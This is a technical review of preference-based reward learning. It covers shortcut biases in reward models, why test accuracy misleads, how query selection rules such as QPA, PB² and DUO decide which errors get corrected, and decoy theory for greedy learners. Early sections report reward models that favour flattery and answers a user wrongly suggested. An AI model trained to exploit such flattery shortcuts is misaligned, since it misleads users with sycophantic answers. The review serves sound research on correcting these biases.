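Researchers who work on language models call such features shortcuts. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) describe the symptom as much lower accuracy on pairs where the shortcut no longer goes along with the preferred answer. In their tests, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model's scores correlated strongly with answer length, and less strongly with tone and flattery of the user.

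The drop in accuracy can be large. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter reward model in the usual way and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of answers separately from their quality. The model ranked 91.3% of the easy pairs correctly. On the hard pairs, where style favours the worse answer, it ranked only 41.3% correctly, which is worse than chance.

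Liu and colleagues' remedy is to rewrite the preferred answer in a plainer style, check how much its lead over the other answer changes, and give less weight to pairs where it changes a lot. Repeating this check throughout training raised accuracy on the hard pairs to 50.0%, while running it only once, before training, lowered accuracy to 38.5%. They explain that the early check picks out the wrong pairs because the reward model has not yet developed its shortcuts. If they are right, a team can't screen out misleading early comparisons just by testing an untrained reward model.

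Shortcuts also persist in reward models trained on plenty of data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the state of the art. When a correct answer opened with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. When the user suggested a wrong answer to questions that each model could otherwise answer correctly, the models favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

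Their results on length show that correcting a bias can introduce the opposite one. An older reward model favoured long answers, as expected. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that bias, penalised long answers instead, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Some evidence suggests that reward models can avoid shortcuts. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a training signal based on how well an answer reflects the intent of the prompt, and accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that data can in principle reveal the factors that actually drive preferences, under certain assumptions about how the data arise. However, the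 proof doesn't show that a few hundred comparisons are enough to identify those factors.

### Why high test accuracy can hide the error

On Reacher, the reward model ranked 96.6% of the test pairs correctly, but the policy trained with it failed nine times out of ten. The test pairs came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour as the training pairs, so they were a poor test of how the model would score an arm spinning at very high speed.

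Tien and colleagues found further evidence of this using EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions that depends on which behaviour it is computed on. For the Feeding task, they compared a reward model trained on noisy labels with one trained on clean labels. The noisy one was closer to the true reward on the training behaviour (0.136 against 0.165) but further from it on the behaviour of the trained policies (0.164 against 0.130). Choosing between them by their EPIC distance on the training data would therefore have selected the model that was less accurate on the policies' behaviour.

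Language models have the same problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training a reward model scores only the policy's own answers to the training prompts, whereas benchmarks usually contain other prompts and other models' answers. Training also moves the policy towards the answers that score highest, so a behaviour that was too rare to affect the test can come to appear in most of its answers.

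Accuracy has a further weakness, which is that it counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which errors matter to policy gradient methods, the usual way of training a language model's policy on a reward. In their simplest case, the push that training gives to an answer y is

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives that answer. An error on an answer that the policy almost never gives has little effect. An answer with a score below the average generally loses probability, so it usually doesn't matter whether its score is slightly too low or far too low. The harmful errors are scores that are too high for bad answers the policy already gives fairly often.

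Some reward model errors help the policy learn. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and every other answer has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so training pushes the policy towards the mediocre answer about 26 times as strongly as towards the best one. The policy quickly moves towards the mediocre answer and can get stuck there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy moves directly to the best answer.

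These results have exceptions that matter for early mistakes. Scoring an answer too low is harmful if it is the best answer. The guarantee about rare answers holds only if their starting probability is exponentially small in the length of training, so an error that is harmless in a short run may be harmful in a long one. The theory also assumes a simple policy with a single prompt and a reward model that never changes.

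Experiments with real language models support the practical conclusion. Shang and colleagues trained four models with each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a separate gold reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced was below 0.4, and in some settings negative. Versions of accuracy that ignored probably harmless errors usually predicted improvement better, but still not well.

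### From reward error to value error

The bound from *RIME* mentioned earlier, δ / (1 − γ), turns an average reward error of at most δ on the behaviour of a policy π into a limit on the average error in π's long-run value. It comes from adding up the errors step by step. The error in value is at most the error in the reward at that step plus γ times the error in value from the next step onwards. Because the averages are over π's long-run behaviour, the next step has the same distribution and the same average reward error. Repeating the argument gives

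δ + γδ + γ²δ + ... = δ / (1 − γ)

The multiplier is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so small errors matter much more in tasks where rewards far in the future count.

The bound covers only the situations and actions that π visits, so choosing between two policies requires a separate bound for each. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the reward model rates a new policy B 10 points above the current policy A. If the model's average error on A's behaviour is at most 0.01, its estimate of A's value is off by at most 1 point on average. But if B does things that no comparison has covered, the model's average error on B's behaviour might be 0.5, and its estimate of B's value could be off by up to 50 points.

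## How the policy's behaviour decides which comparisons get labelled

Judges can compare only what the policy has produced, and the policy mostly produces what the reward model scores highly. An error in the reward model therefore affects how likely it is to be corrected. If a bad behaviour's score is too high, the policy produces it more often, judges see it beside other behaviours, and their choices bring the score down. A good behaviour whose score is too low may keep that score, because the policy produces it less often and judges rarely see it.

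### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, offered an explanation for why people and organisations often seem averse to risk and change that doesn't require a cautious temperament. Anyone who repeats what has worked and drops what has failed will sometimes drop a good option that failed through bad luck, and will then never learn that it was good. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one or a cold one.

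A small example shows how the bias arises. Suppose an option pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its true value is 0. Each learner tries it once, and tries it a second time only if the first result was good. Half the learners get −1, stop, and believe the option is worth −1. A quarter get +1 twice and believe it is worth 1. The remaining quarter get +1 and then −1, and correctly believe it is worth 0. The average belief is

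½ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = −0.25

Every result was a fair draw, but the learners who were too pessimistic stopped collecting results and those who were too optimistic did not.

The bias doesn't require complete avoidance. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who sample an option less when they think it is inferior. Suppose a learner in the example tries the option once more after a bad first result and nine more times after a good one. The average belief is then −0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, or −0.2 overall. A language model with a KL penalty is closer to this case, because it still gives low-scoring answers occasionally. Rare sampling only delays the correction, though, while stopping altogether prevents it. After 99 further tries, even the learners with a bad first result believe on average that the option is worth −0.01.

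Preference training differs from this example because a comparison shows only which of two behaviours is better. Suppose a robot has settled on one way of walking and abandoned another. Two clips of the current walk have true rewards of 1.2 and 1.0, but the reward model scores them at 5.2 and 5.0. The abandoned walk has a true reward of 3, but the model scores it at 1. The model predicts that a judge will prefer the first clip of the current walk to the second 55% of the time, which is exactly right because the difference between their scores is correct. Comparing clips of the current walk therefore can't reveal that its scores are far too high. So the correction of overrated behaviour, the more reliable half of the asymmetry, also depends on some comparisons including a different behaviour.

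### Sampling bias in active learning

Active learning is the study of how a learner should choose which examples to have labelled. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta gives an example in which a sensible-looking choice leads to a permanent error. The data are points on a line, each labelled positive or negative, and the learner has to pick a threshold and call everything to the right of it positive. The points form four groups, from left to right:

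- 45% of the points, all negative
- 5%, all positive
- 5%, in the centre, with a negative left half and a positive right half
- 45%, all positive

The best threshold is just to the left of the small positive group. It misclassifies only the negative half of the central group, for an error of 2.5%. A threshold in the middle of the central group misclassifies the whole small positive group, for an error of 5%.

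A common strategy is to label a few random points, fit a threshold, label the point nearest to it, and repeat. If the random points all come from the two large groups, the first threshold falls in the central group, and every point labelled afterwards is in that group too. The small positive group is classified as negative and lies too far from the threshold to be chosen for labelling. The error therefore converges to 5%, even with infinitely many labels.

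With ten random starting points, the chance of missing the small positive group is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A learner whose first points include one from that group, and none from the centre, will find the better threshold. Two copies of the same learner can therefore differ permanently by 2.5 percentage points because of their first ten labels, which is lock-in in the strict sense.

Dasgupta's remedy is to keep every threshold that fits the labels so far, and to ask about any point that those thresholds classify differently. When the labels come only from the two large groups, every threshold between those groups remains. These thresholds classify the small positive group differently, so the learner asks about it. *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, by Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, instead uses weights to correct for the learner's tendency to ask about some points more than others.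 If a point had a one in ten chance of getting a label, its label counts ten times.

Both remedies are harder to apply in preference training. Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a set of comparisons, so engineers train a few and hope that they differ where it matters. A deeper problem is that the policy has to produce a behaviour before anyone can ask about it, whereas Dasgupta's learner has all the points from the start and only fails to ask about some of them. If the policy has no chance of producing a behaviour, no weighting can make up for its absence.

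### Three rules for choosing pairs

Robot control has the most experiments on query selection. Most of them use the training loop in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated judges. Before any labelling, the policy explores unfamiliar situations so that the first comparisons cover a range of movements. A replay buffer stores past behaviour, and in each labelling session the query selection rule picks pairs of clips from the buffer.

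To see how the rules differ, suppose a robot is learning to walk, and early labels have left two errors in its reward model. The model scores diving forward too high and slow, upright steps too low.

**Uniform sampling** takes clips at random from the query buffer, which in the standard setup holds the latest 100 trajectories. If 1% of the clips show slow steps, about 2% of random pairs include one, and there is a 13% chance that 100 labelled pairs include none. Uniform sampling will therefore probably expose the low score for stepping if the robot has stepped recently. It is slower to expose an error about a new habit. If the robot began diving only in the latest ten trajectories, 81% of pairs will contain no clips from those trajectories. If the robot never took slow steps, or the buffer has discarded the trajectories in which it did, uniform sampling can't expose the low score for stepping.

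**Ensemble disagreement** starts with a large random batch of pairs from the same buffer. Several reward models, typically three networks with different starting weights, predict the judge's choice for each pair, and the judge labels the pairs whose predictions vary most. If only one network overrates diving, the rule will soon pick a pair containing a dive. But if all three overrate diving because they learned from the same early labels, their predictions will agree and the rule will tend to skip those pairs. Disagreement is therefore better at finding errors caused by a network's random starting weights than those caused by the labels.

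The three reward networks in an ensemble may also differ too little for their disagreement to be useful. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) trained a separate policy on each member of an ensemble in a navigation task on an open square. The learned reward functions looked very similar, and the policies took overlapping routes. This may be one reason earlier researchers often found that choosing comparisons by disagreement worked only slightly better than choosing them at random.

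**Near on-policy selection** uses only very recent behaviour. QPA, the best-known version, picks random pairs from the latest ten trajectories on most tasks. In the standard walking task, ten trajectories cover 10,000 steps of practice and labelling sessions are 20,000 steps apart, so every clip shows what the robot did after the previous session's labels. If the robot has started diving, the next session will probably show it diving, but no new label will involve slow steps if the robot stopped taking them before the previous session.

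### The case for labels near the current policy

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced QPA in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* because they thought the other rules wasted labels. They first trained an agent to cross a square from one corner to the opposite corner, using only eight labels. Uniform sampling and ensemble disagreement mostly chose clips from places the current policy no longer visited. Labels on these clips might improve the reward model overall, but they did little to help the agent choose its next move. The agent learned considerably faster when the clips came from its recent behaviour.

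They then tested QPA on six locomotion tasks and three manipulation tasks, with a simulated judge that made no mistakes. The main comparisons were with PEBBLE, the standard method, and SURF, which stretches a small set of labels by having the reward model label further pairs itself. Both used ensemble disagreement. Some of the results, averaged over five runs, were:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on true reward |
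|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a door (success) | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

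QPA had the best average on every task, but part of its advantage was that it learned faster. On the walking task, its lead over PEBBLE fell from 467 points with 60 labels to 291 with 150, and its lead over SURF ended at 32. The results also varied a lot. On the quadruped task, QPA averaged 670 with a standard deviation of 302.

The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule, because QPA makes two other changes. It takes half of the policy's training data from recent experience, and it cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter ones. When Hu and colleagues changed only the selection rule in PEBBLE, performance improved greatly on all three tasks they tried. QPA also beat PEBBLE on a running task with 100 labels from two people.

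They support the method with the δ/(1 − γ) bound from the previous section, plus a term for errors in learning the value function. Labelling behaviour close to the policy's own reduces δ, the average reward error on the policy's behaviour, and so tightens the bound. But δ can be zero even if the reward model badly underrates slow steps, as long as the robot never takes them.

The most direct test of the dispute comes from Hu and colleagues, who took 20% or 50% of QPA's pairs from the entire replay buffer and the rest from recent behaviour. Performance fell, and they concluded that exploring with queries wastes labels. The result is good evidence against spending many labels on old behaviour, which usually comes from a worse policy, but weaker evidence against exploration, since a replay buffer contains only what the policy has already done. Performance also fell when they removed the part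 of the learning algorithm that encourages the policy to vary its actions, so QPA depends on the policy trying new things even though its selection rule doesn't favour them.

QPA's buffer can also be too small. Hu and colleagues tried buffers of 5, 10 and 50 trajectories. Fifty was too many on a quadruped running task, but five was not always better than ten, possibly because clips from so few trajectories look alike and comparing them gives the reward model little information.

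### The case for looking further away

Two groups have since argued that labels near the policy cover too little behaviour. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the milder criticism in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They are concerned about distribution shift close to the current policy. The reward model is unreliable just outside the behaviour in its comparisons, and the next policy update may depend on its scores there.

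Zhu and colleagues' method, proximal policy exploration, sends the policy into thinly sampled regions close to its current behaviour. It also selects a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar trajectories for labelling, so that the reward model gains coverage without losing accuracy where it was already good. They report that this made better use of both labels and environment interaction on continuous control tasks. An earlier workshop version, *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), used policy-aligned queries like QPA's and found that encouraging diverse feedback helped substantially.

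This amends QPA more than it rejects it. If the robot dives forward and slightly longer strides would be better, the method has a good chance of finding them. But exploration that stays close to the current policy may not reach a better gait that is very different from anything the robot now does.

*SENIOR* (2025) goes further from the policy, but only towards situations that already appear in the labelled data. It gives the policy a bonus for visiting a situation according to the ratio

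density in the preference data / density in the policy's experience

and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The aim is to send the policy to situations that people favour but that it has seldom visited. If a situation has a density of 0.04 in the preference data and 0.01 in experience, the ratio is 4, while at 0.04 and 0.08 it is only 0.5. This could bring back slow steps if judges had once preferred them and the policy had later dropped them. It is less use for a behaviour that has never appeared in a comparison. The bonus also shrinks exponentially during training, so most of the exploration happens early.

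### Several policies instead of one

Driss and colleagues make the stronger criticism, which is that a single policy can settle on a small part of what people would like and then supply comparisons only from that part. Their method, PB², trains three policies on one shared reward model. One of them, the anchor, simply maximises the learned reward. The other two maximise

r(s, a) + λ · log q(i | s)

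where s is the situation, a is the action, and q(i | s) is the probability that a separate network, shown only s, gives to policy i as the one that visited it. If all three policies visit a place equally often, q is 1/3 and the second term is about −1.1 times λ. If only policy i goes there, q is close to 1 and the term is close to 0. So the policies gain by going to different places. Judges then compare clips from different policies, which makes the pairs easier to tell apart.

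In a maze task, PB² and QPA began with the same four labels and learned similar reward models, which wrongly favoured the upper left. As more labels arrived, QPA's policy concentrated increasingly on the upper left, and it was still there after 20 labels. In PB², one of the three policies had found a better route by the twelfth label. Judges compared this route with the other two policies' behaviour, the reward model changed, and by the sixteenth label all three policies were following the better route.

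This is the clearest example of how a query selection method can determine whether an early error lasts. But it is a single illustration, and QPA was not always stuck. The averages over five runs, where higher is better, were:

| Task | Labels | PB² | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open square | 4 | −211 | −406 |
| Open square | 6 | −141 | −285 |
| Open square | 8 | −179 | −235 |
| Open square | 10 | −127 | −112 |
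| Maze | 8 | 19 | 31 |
| Maze | 12 | 85 | 64 |
| Maze | 16 | 132 | 116 |
| Maze | 20 | 146 | 111 |

On the open square, QPA began far behind PB² but had caught up by ten labels, so its early disadvantage only delayed it. In the maze, PB² began slightly behind and then moved ahead, with its largest lead at 20 labels. The walls may explain the difference, because they can trap a policy where every small change looks worse. The maze runs were too short to show whether QPA would eventually have escaped.

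This kind of trap seems less common in the locomotion tasks, where PB² and QPA did about equally well with a perfect judge. PB² had an advantage when the simulated judge chose at random between clips of similar quality. In the harshest version, the judge guessed whenever two returns differed by less than 10% of the larger one, as with returns of 100 and 92. PB² then scored about 750 on the walking task, against about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. Comparing a policy with itself produces many pairs with similar returns, so a narrow selection rule can waste labels even when there is no neglected alternative to find.

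Driss and colleagues also tested whether several policies would be enough without the bonus. They gave each policy its own reward network from an ensemble and concluded that this version behaved much like QPA. That is fair for the locomotion tasks, but on the open square with six labels it scored −168, much closer to PB² than to QPA. Ensembles may therefore provide more variety than the paper's conclusion suggests, although five runs are too few to be sure.

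PB² is better at revealing alternatives that the reward model slightly underrates than ones it badly underrates, because a policy gets the bonus only while its return under the learned reward is at least 90% of the anchor's. Suppose the anchor's predicted return is 100. A policy that finds a route with a predicted return of 95 can keep exploring it, but if the prediction is 60, the policy loses the bonus and training pulls it back towards behaviour the reward model already scores highly. After every labelling session, the two exploring policies also restart as copies of the anchor, which keeps them competent but limits how far their behaviour can diverge from the anchor's.

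### DUO

In *DUO*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues try to get labels that are both varied and close to the current policy. Their method chooses pairs in three steps.

It begins by measuring how likely the current policy would be to take the actions in each stored trajectory:

O(τ) = Σ log π(a_t | s_t)

DUO measures how many standard deviations this sum is above the buffer average, and samples trajectories in proportion to that number. If the average is −500 and the standard deviation is 100, a trajectory with a sum of −300 is twice as likely to be chosen as one with −400. Trajectories below the average are never chosen. Unlike QPA, DUO can use an old trajectory if the policy would still act that way.

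Next, an ensemble of three reward models predicts the judge's choice for pairs of clips from those trajectories. DUO drops any pair for which all three favour the same clip, and ranks the rest by the difference between the highest and lowest predictions. Predictions of 0.30, 0.55 and 0.80 give a difference of 0.50, so the pair ranks high. Predictions of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 give a difference of 0.04, so the pair ranks low. A rule that chose pairs with average predictions closest to 0.50 would choose the second pair, but all three models predict a nearly even choice there, and a judge would probably find it hard to decide.

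Finally, DUO groups the remaining pairs by the pattern of predicted reward differences over the clips, and sends one pair from each group to the judge. This prevents the judge from getting ten nearly identical questions in one session.

Feng and colleagues tested DUO on three locomotion tasks and four manipulation tasks, with label budgets from 200 to 10,000. It beat PEBBLE, SURF, QPA and two other methods on most of them. QPA did slightly better on a running task, and on a quadruped task when the simulated judge sometimes made mistakes. On a door-opening task all the methods ended at a similar level, but DUO needed about 2,760 labels while the others used nearly their whole budget. Removing any of DUO's three steps made the results worse.

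Some of the benefit may come from timing. DUO often uses fewer queries per session, so its label budget lasts longer into training. When the researchers spread the other methods' labels over a similar period on the quadruped task, all of them improved, though DUO still did better. Labels collected late in training can correct errors about behaviour that did not exist earlier, so a fixed number of labels may be more useful if a team saves some for later.

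In a small test, one person tried to teach a simulated quadruped to stand and wave its right hind leg. After 150 comparisons, the robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten evaluations, while the one trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up. The test did not include QPA.

DUO selects varied pairs, but only from what the policy already tends to do, and each step could hide an early error about other behaviour. If slow stepping has become unlikely, the first step excludes it. If all three reward models wrongly prefer diving to stepping, the second step discards the pair that would reveal the mistake. The third step uses the learned reward to measure how similar two pairs are, so if the reward model doesn't distinguish between two gaits, the pairs that show them may look redundant. DUO makes better use of labels near the policy, but it doesn't search for neglected alternatives.

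### How many labels to spend elsewhere

Much of this dispute arises because the two sides compared labels near the policy with different alternatives. Hu and colleagues found labels on old behaviour less useful, while Driss and colleagues found labels on new behaviour useful in a maze and with an unreliable judge. Both findings can be true. Old clips are worth checking if the policy once did something good and then stopped doing it, but only exploration can help if the policy has never done it.

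Whether spending labels on exploration raises the average score depends on how much it lowers the score of a normal run and how often it rescues an unlucky one. As a hypothetical example, suppose a team labels only recent behaviour and scores 800 in nine runs out of ten. In the tenth, unlucky early labels hide the best gait and the score is 300, so the average is 750. If the team instead spends a fifth of its labels on exploration, normal runs score 770, and some unlucky runs also reach 770 while the rest stay at 300. The average is then higher than 750 only if exploration rescues more than 57% of the unlucky runs.

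None of these studies measured how often early labels hide a better behaviour or how often exploration finds it again. Measuring either would take forked-run tests. The maze example was not such a test, because it kept the first labels the same and changed the method. Small benchmarks can also favour the narrow rule by chance. In the hypothetical case, there is a 59% chance that none of five runs is unlucky, and exploration would then appear to lose 30 points for no benefit.

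## When later labels never expose the mistake

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions. One succeeds 70% of the time and the other 50%, but the learner doesn't know this. It tries each action once, then always picks the one with the higher success rate so far. In 15% of runs (0.3 × 0.5), the better action fails its only try and the worse one succeeds. The better action's observed success rate is then 0%. The worse action's rate starts at 100% and drifts down towards 50%, but after one success it can never reach 0%, so the learner never tries the better action again. Over the next 10,000 tries, it gets about 2,000 fewer successes than it would have with the better action.

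The full risk is larger than 15%, because in another 15% of runs both actions fail their first try. Both rates then stay at 0% until one action succeeds, and that action leads permanently. If the learner breaks ties at random, the worse action succeeds first in 5 out of 12 of these runs, which brings the total to about 21%. A few of the runs in which both actions succeed at first also go wrong later, when the better action has a bad streak.

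This is lock-in in the strict sense, because two copies of the learner can differ by 20 percentage points forever as a result of their first two tries. The later results are accurate, but they are about the wrong action.

### Decoys

The learner in this example treats its two actions as unrelated, whereas a reward model generalises, so a result for one action changes its scores for others. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when generalisation is enough for a greedy learner to recover from an early mistake. (A "bandit" is a problem of repeated choice under uncertainty.) Their learner starts with a finite set of candidate reward functions, one of which is true. In each round it finds the candidate with the best least-squares fit to the results so far and takes the action that this candidate scores highest.

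Write f* for the true reward function and a* for the action that is truly best. A decoy is another candidate, f_dec, whose favourite action a_dec satisfies

f_dec(a_dec) = f*(a_dec) < f*(a*)

So a decoy recommends an inferior action but predicts that action's reward correctly. In the opening example, the true rewards are (0.7, 0.5). A candidate with rewards (0.3, 0.5) is a decoy because it recommends the second action and correctly predicts its 50% success rate.

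The opposite property is self-identifiability. An inferior action is self-identifiable if its true average reward is enough to show that it isn't the best, because every candidate that gives it this reward scores some other action higher. The problem is self-identifiable if this holds for every inferior action, which is the same as having no decoy among the candidates. Suppose the learner knows from the start that the two success rates add up to 120%, which rules out (0.3, 0.5) as a candidate. Once the learner has tried the second action often enough to see that it succeeds half the time, it can work out that the first succeeds 70% of the time.

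Slivkins and colleagues prove a result in each direction:

- If the problem is self-identifiable, the learner's expected total loss after t rounds is at most T₀ + (K/Γ)² · O(log t), whatever happened in the T₀ rounds of starting data.
- If the truth has a decoy and the starting data consist of one result per action, then with some positive probability the learner takes the decoy's favourite action in every later round. Its expected total loss therefore grows in proportion to t.

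K is the number of actions. Γ is the smallest non-zero difference between any action's reward under the true function and its reward under any other candidate. Every finite problem of this kind falls under one result or the other.

### How the learner gets stuck

The proof of the second result requires two chance events. The starting result for every action except a_dec must be within Γ/2 of the reward the decoy predicts for it, and the running average for a_dec must stay within Γ/2 of its true reward forever. Γ is now measured from the decoy instead of the truth, so any candidate that disagrees with the decoy about an action differs from it by at least Γ and lies further from that action's average result. The decoy is therefore the best fit, and the learner takes a_dec. The new result concerns only a_dec, whose reward the decoy predicts correctly, so the decoy is the best fit in the next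 round too. The two events are independent because they involve different actions, and each has a positive probability.

For the first result, suppose the learner has taken an inferior action on the order of K/Γ² times, up to logarithmic factors. The action's average result is then very probably within Γ/2 of the truth. Slivkins and colleagues show that any candidate with a different reward for this action fits the whole dataset worse than the true function does. The best-fitting candidate must therefore give the action its true reward. By self-identifiability, such a candidate gives some other action a higher reward, so the learner stops taking the inferior one.

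The probability of getting stuck can be tiny. The theorem guarantees only that it is at least exp(−O(K/Γ²)). With ten actions and a Γ of 0.1, the exponent is −1,000 times an unknown constant. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that the probability "could be quite low", so greedy learning may "fail" in their sense on a problem where it gets stuck only once in a billion runs.

The probability of permanent failure can also be much higher than the proof suggests. Suppose the only candidates are the truth (0.7, 0.5) and the decoy (0.3, 0.5), and every result is the true reward plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The two chance events in the proof have a joint probability below 3%. But the decoy fits better whenever the first action's starting result is below 0.5, which happens 42% of the time. After that, results from the second action can't separate the candidates because both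 predict 0.5. So the theorem shows that permanent failure is possible but doesn't give a useful estimate of how common it is.

A larger first batch lowers the risk but doesn't necessarily remove it. In a more general version of the theorem, a learner that starts with many results for each option can still get stuck with positive probability.

### Which problems have decoys

Decoys are common. Suppose an answer can be formal or informal and detailed or brief, and its true reward is the sum of ±0.8 for formality and ±0.2 for detail. The best answer is formal and detailed, with a reward of 1.0. After unlucky early results, the learner estimates the weights as 0.4 for formality and −0.2 for detail. It now ranks the formal, brief answer highest, with a predicted reward of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which matches that answer's true reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The learner predicts only 0.2 for the formal,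 detailed answer and never tries it.

The same construction works for almost every problem with linear rewards. It reverses the sign of the least important feature, then rescales the weights until the prediction for the new top-ranked action is correct. Slivkins and colleagues also find decoys for almost all problems in two other families, one where rewards follow a polynomial curve and one where the only assumption is that similar actions have similar rewards. In the second family, a decoy can be a reward function that peaks at the current top-ranked action and falls on every side.

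Later labels are more likely to expose the mistake when the learner faces varied situations, as a language model does with its prompts. If rewards are linear and the situations vary enough, the results of any fixed policy determine every weight, so there are no decoys. But variety doesn't help if a feature occurs in only one kind of action. Suppose jokes add a point to the reward, but early results suggest that they subtract one. If only one kind of answer contains jokes, the learner can avoid that kind and never test the weight, even over thousands of different prompts. If the learner assumes only that similar prompts and answers have similar rewards, almost every problem has a decoy again, even with varied prompts.

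A neural reward model lies between these cases. It generalises further than similarity alone allows, but less precisely than a linear formula whose features are all known. There is no practical way to check whether the functions it can represent include a decoy. Experiments on greedy learning in general have also had mixed results, and Slivkins and colleagues mention large-scale tests in which greedy learning did well.

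Their results for infinite sets of candidate functions show that the best-fitting function may keep changing forever while the action it ranks highest stays the same. So if a reward model's weights still change after every batch of labels, that isn't evidence that the policy will recover from an early mistake.

### Comparing an answer with itself

Slivkins and colleagues assume that the learner sees the reward of each action it takes. They explicitly exclude problems where the feedback doesn't include the reward. Preference comparisons don't include it, so their theorem is probably too optimistic for preference training.

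If a policy always gives the same answer, both answers in every pair are identical, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 50% chance that either is preferred, whatever the reward model's scores. The loss is then log 2, or about 0.69, for every reward function. Its gradient is zero, so the label does not update the reward model.

When a learner observes rewards directly, a decoy has to predict the reward of the action it rates highest correctly, because the results would expose an exaggeration. Under self-comparison, a decoy can overrate that action without being exposed, as in the earlier example of the robot's current walk. Background knowledge is also less useful. The learner that knew the two success rates added up to 120% escaped its mistake by measuring the second action's rate at 50%, which implied 70% for the first, but self-comparison doesn't provide such a measurement.

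Real policies vary their answers, so the problem is a matter of degree. If a policy gives one kind of answer 99% of the time, about 98% of its pairs contain two answers of that kind. Labels on those pairs can still improve how the reward model ranks answers of that kind, but only the remaining 2% can show that another kind is better.

### The case for greedy collection

Unlike the learners above, language models are trained with a KL penalty, which keeps the policy from ever completely dropping an answer that the reference policy gives. Wu and colleagues prove that this can be enough for greedy collection to succeed.

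In each round of their algorithm, the current policy generates one answer to a prompt, the reference policy generates another, and a judge chooses between them. The algorithm then refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far and computes the exact KL-penalised policy for the new scores. It adds no exploration bonus (extra reward for answers whose value is uncertain).

Wu and colleagues measure success by regret, the total shortfall over all rounds between the policy's KL-penalised reward and the best achievable one. A stuck policy's regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, but they show that regret grows only with the logarithm of T. The shortfall in round t shrinks roughly like 1/t, so the learner loses about as much between rounds 1,000 and 10,000 as between rounds 10,000 and 100,000.

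Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, sharpened this result, and their proof makes it easier to see why the penalty helps. It's simplest when the learner observes rewards between 0 and 1:

1. The shortfall in round t is at most η times the reward model's average squared error, measured on the answers of some KL-penalised policy.
2. Any two KL-penalised policies give the same answer with probabilities that differ by a factor of at most exp(2η). The policies of all earlier rounds therefore produced the answers that matter now, and the reward model has already fitted that data. This limits the squared error to 72 · exp(2η)/(t − 1), times a logarithmic term.
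3. Adding up 1/t over T rounds gives roughly log T.

The resulting bound on regret has the order

η · exp(2η) · log T · log(N · T/δ)

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Wang and colleagues obtain the same order for Bradley-Terry comparisons using Wu and colleagues' algorithm. The candidates may include decoys, but a decoy can't trap this learner, because the learner never stops producing the answers that would expose it.

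Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves a stronger guarantee for a weaker criterion, which ignores the policy's probabilities and checks only whether the reward model ranks the truly best answer first. By this measure, total expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. The algorithm draws both answers from the current policy, which is closer to common practice than Wu and colleagues' design.

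Kang assumes that every candidate reward function has a single best answer with a clear lead over the rest. Under this and some technical conditions, a candidate that ranks the wrong answer first must predict judges' choices measurably worse than the true function does. The KL penalty keeps the current policy close enough to the reference policy that part of this difference remains detectable in every round. The probability that the wrong candidate still fits the labels better than the true function then falls exponentially with the number of labels, so these probabilities have a finite sum.

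If these theorems described real training, later labels would always eventually expose an early mistake. Whether the theorems do describe it depends on their assumptions and on the size of their constants.

### What the guarantees assume

All three papers assume that the reward model can represent the true reward. If it can't, even frequent comparisons of a good answer may leave that answer's score wrong. Kang's requirement of a clear favourite is stricter because it excludes a reward model that scores all answers equally, a natural starting point for training.

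The theorems also assume a fixed reference policy, but some systems, including the one by Asghari and colleagues, update the reference during training. Each update resets the limit on how rare an answer can become. With rewards between 0 and 1 and η at 1, replacing the reference with the latest policy ten times could leave an answer about 22,000 times rarer than at the start.

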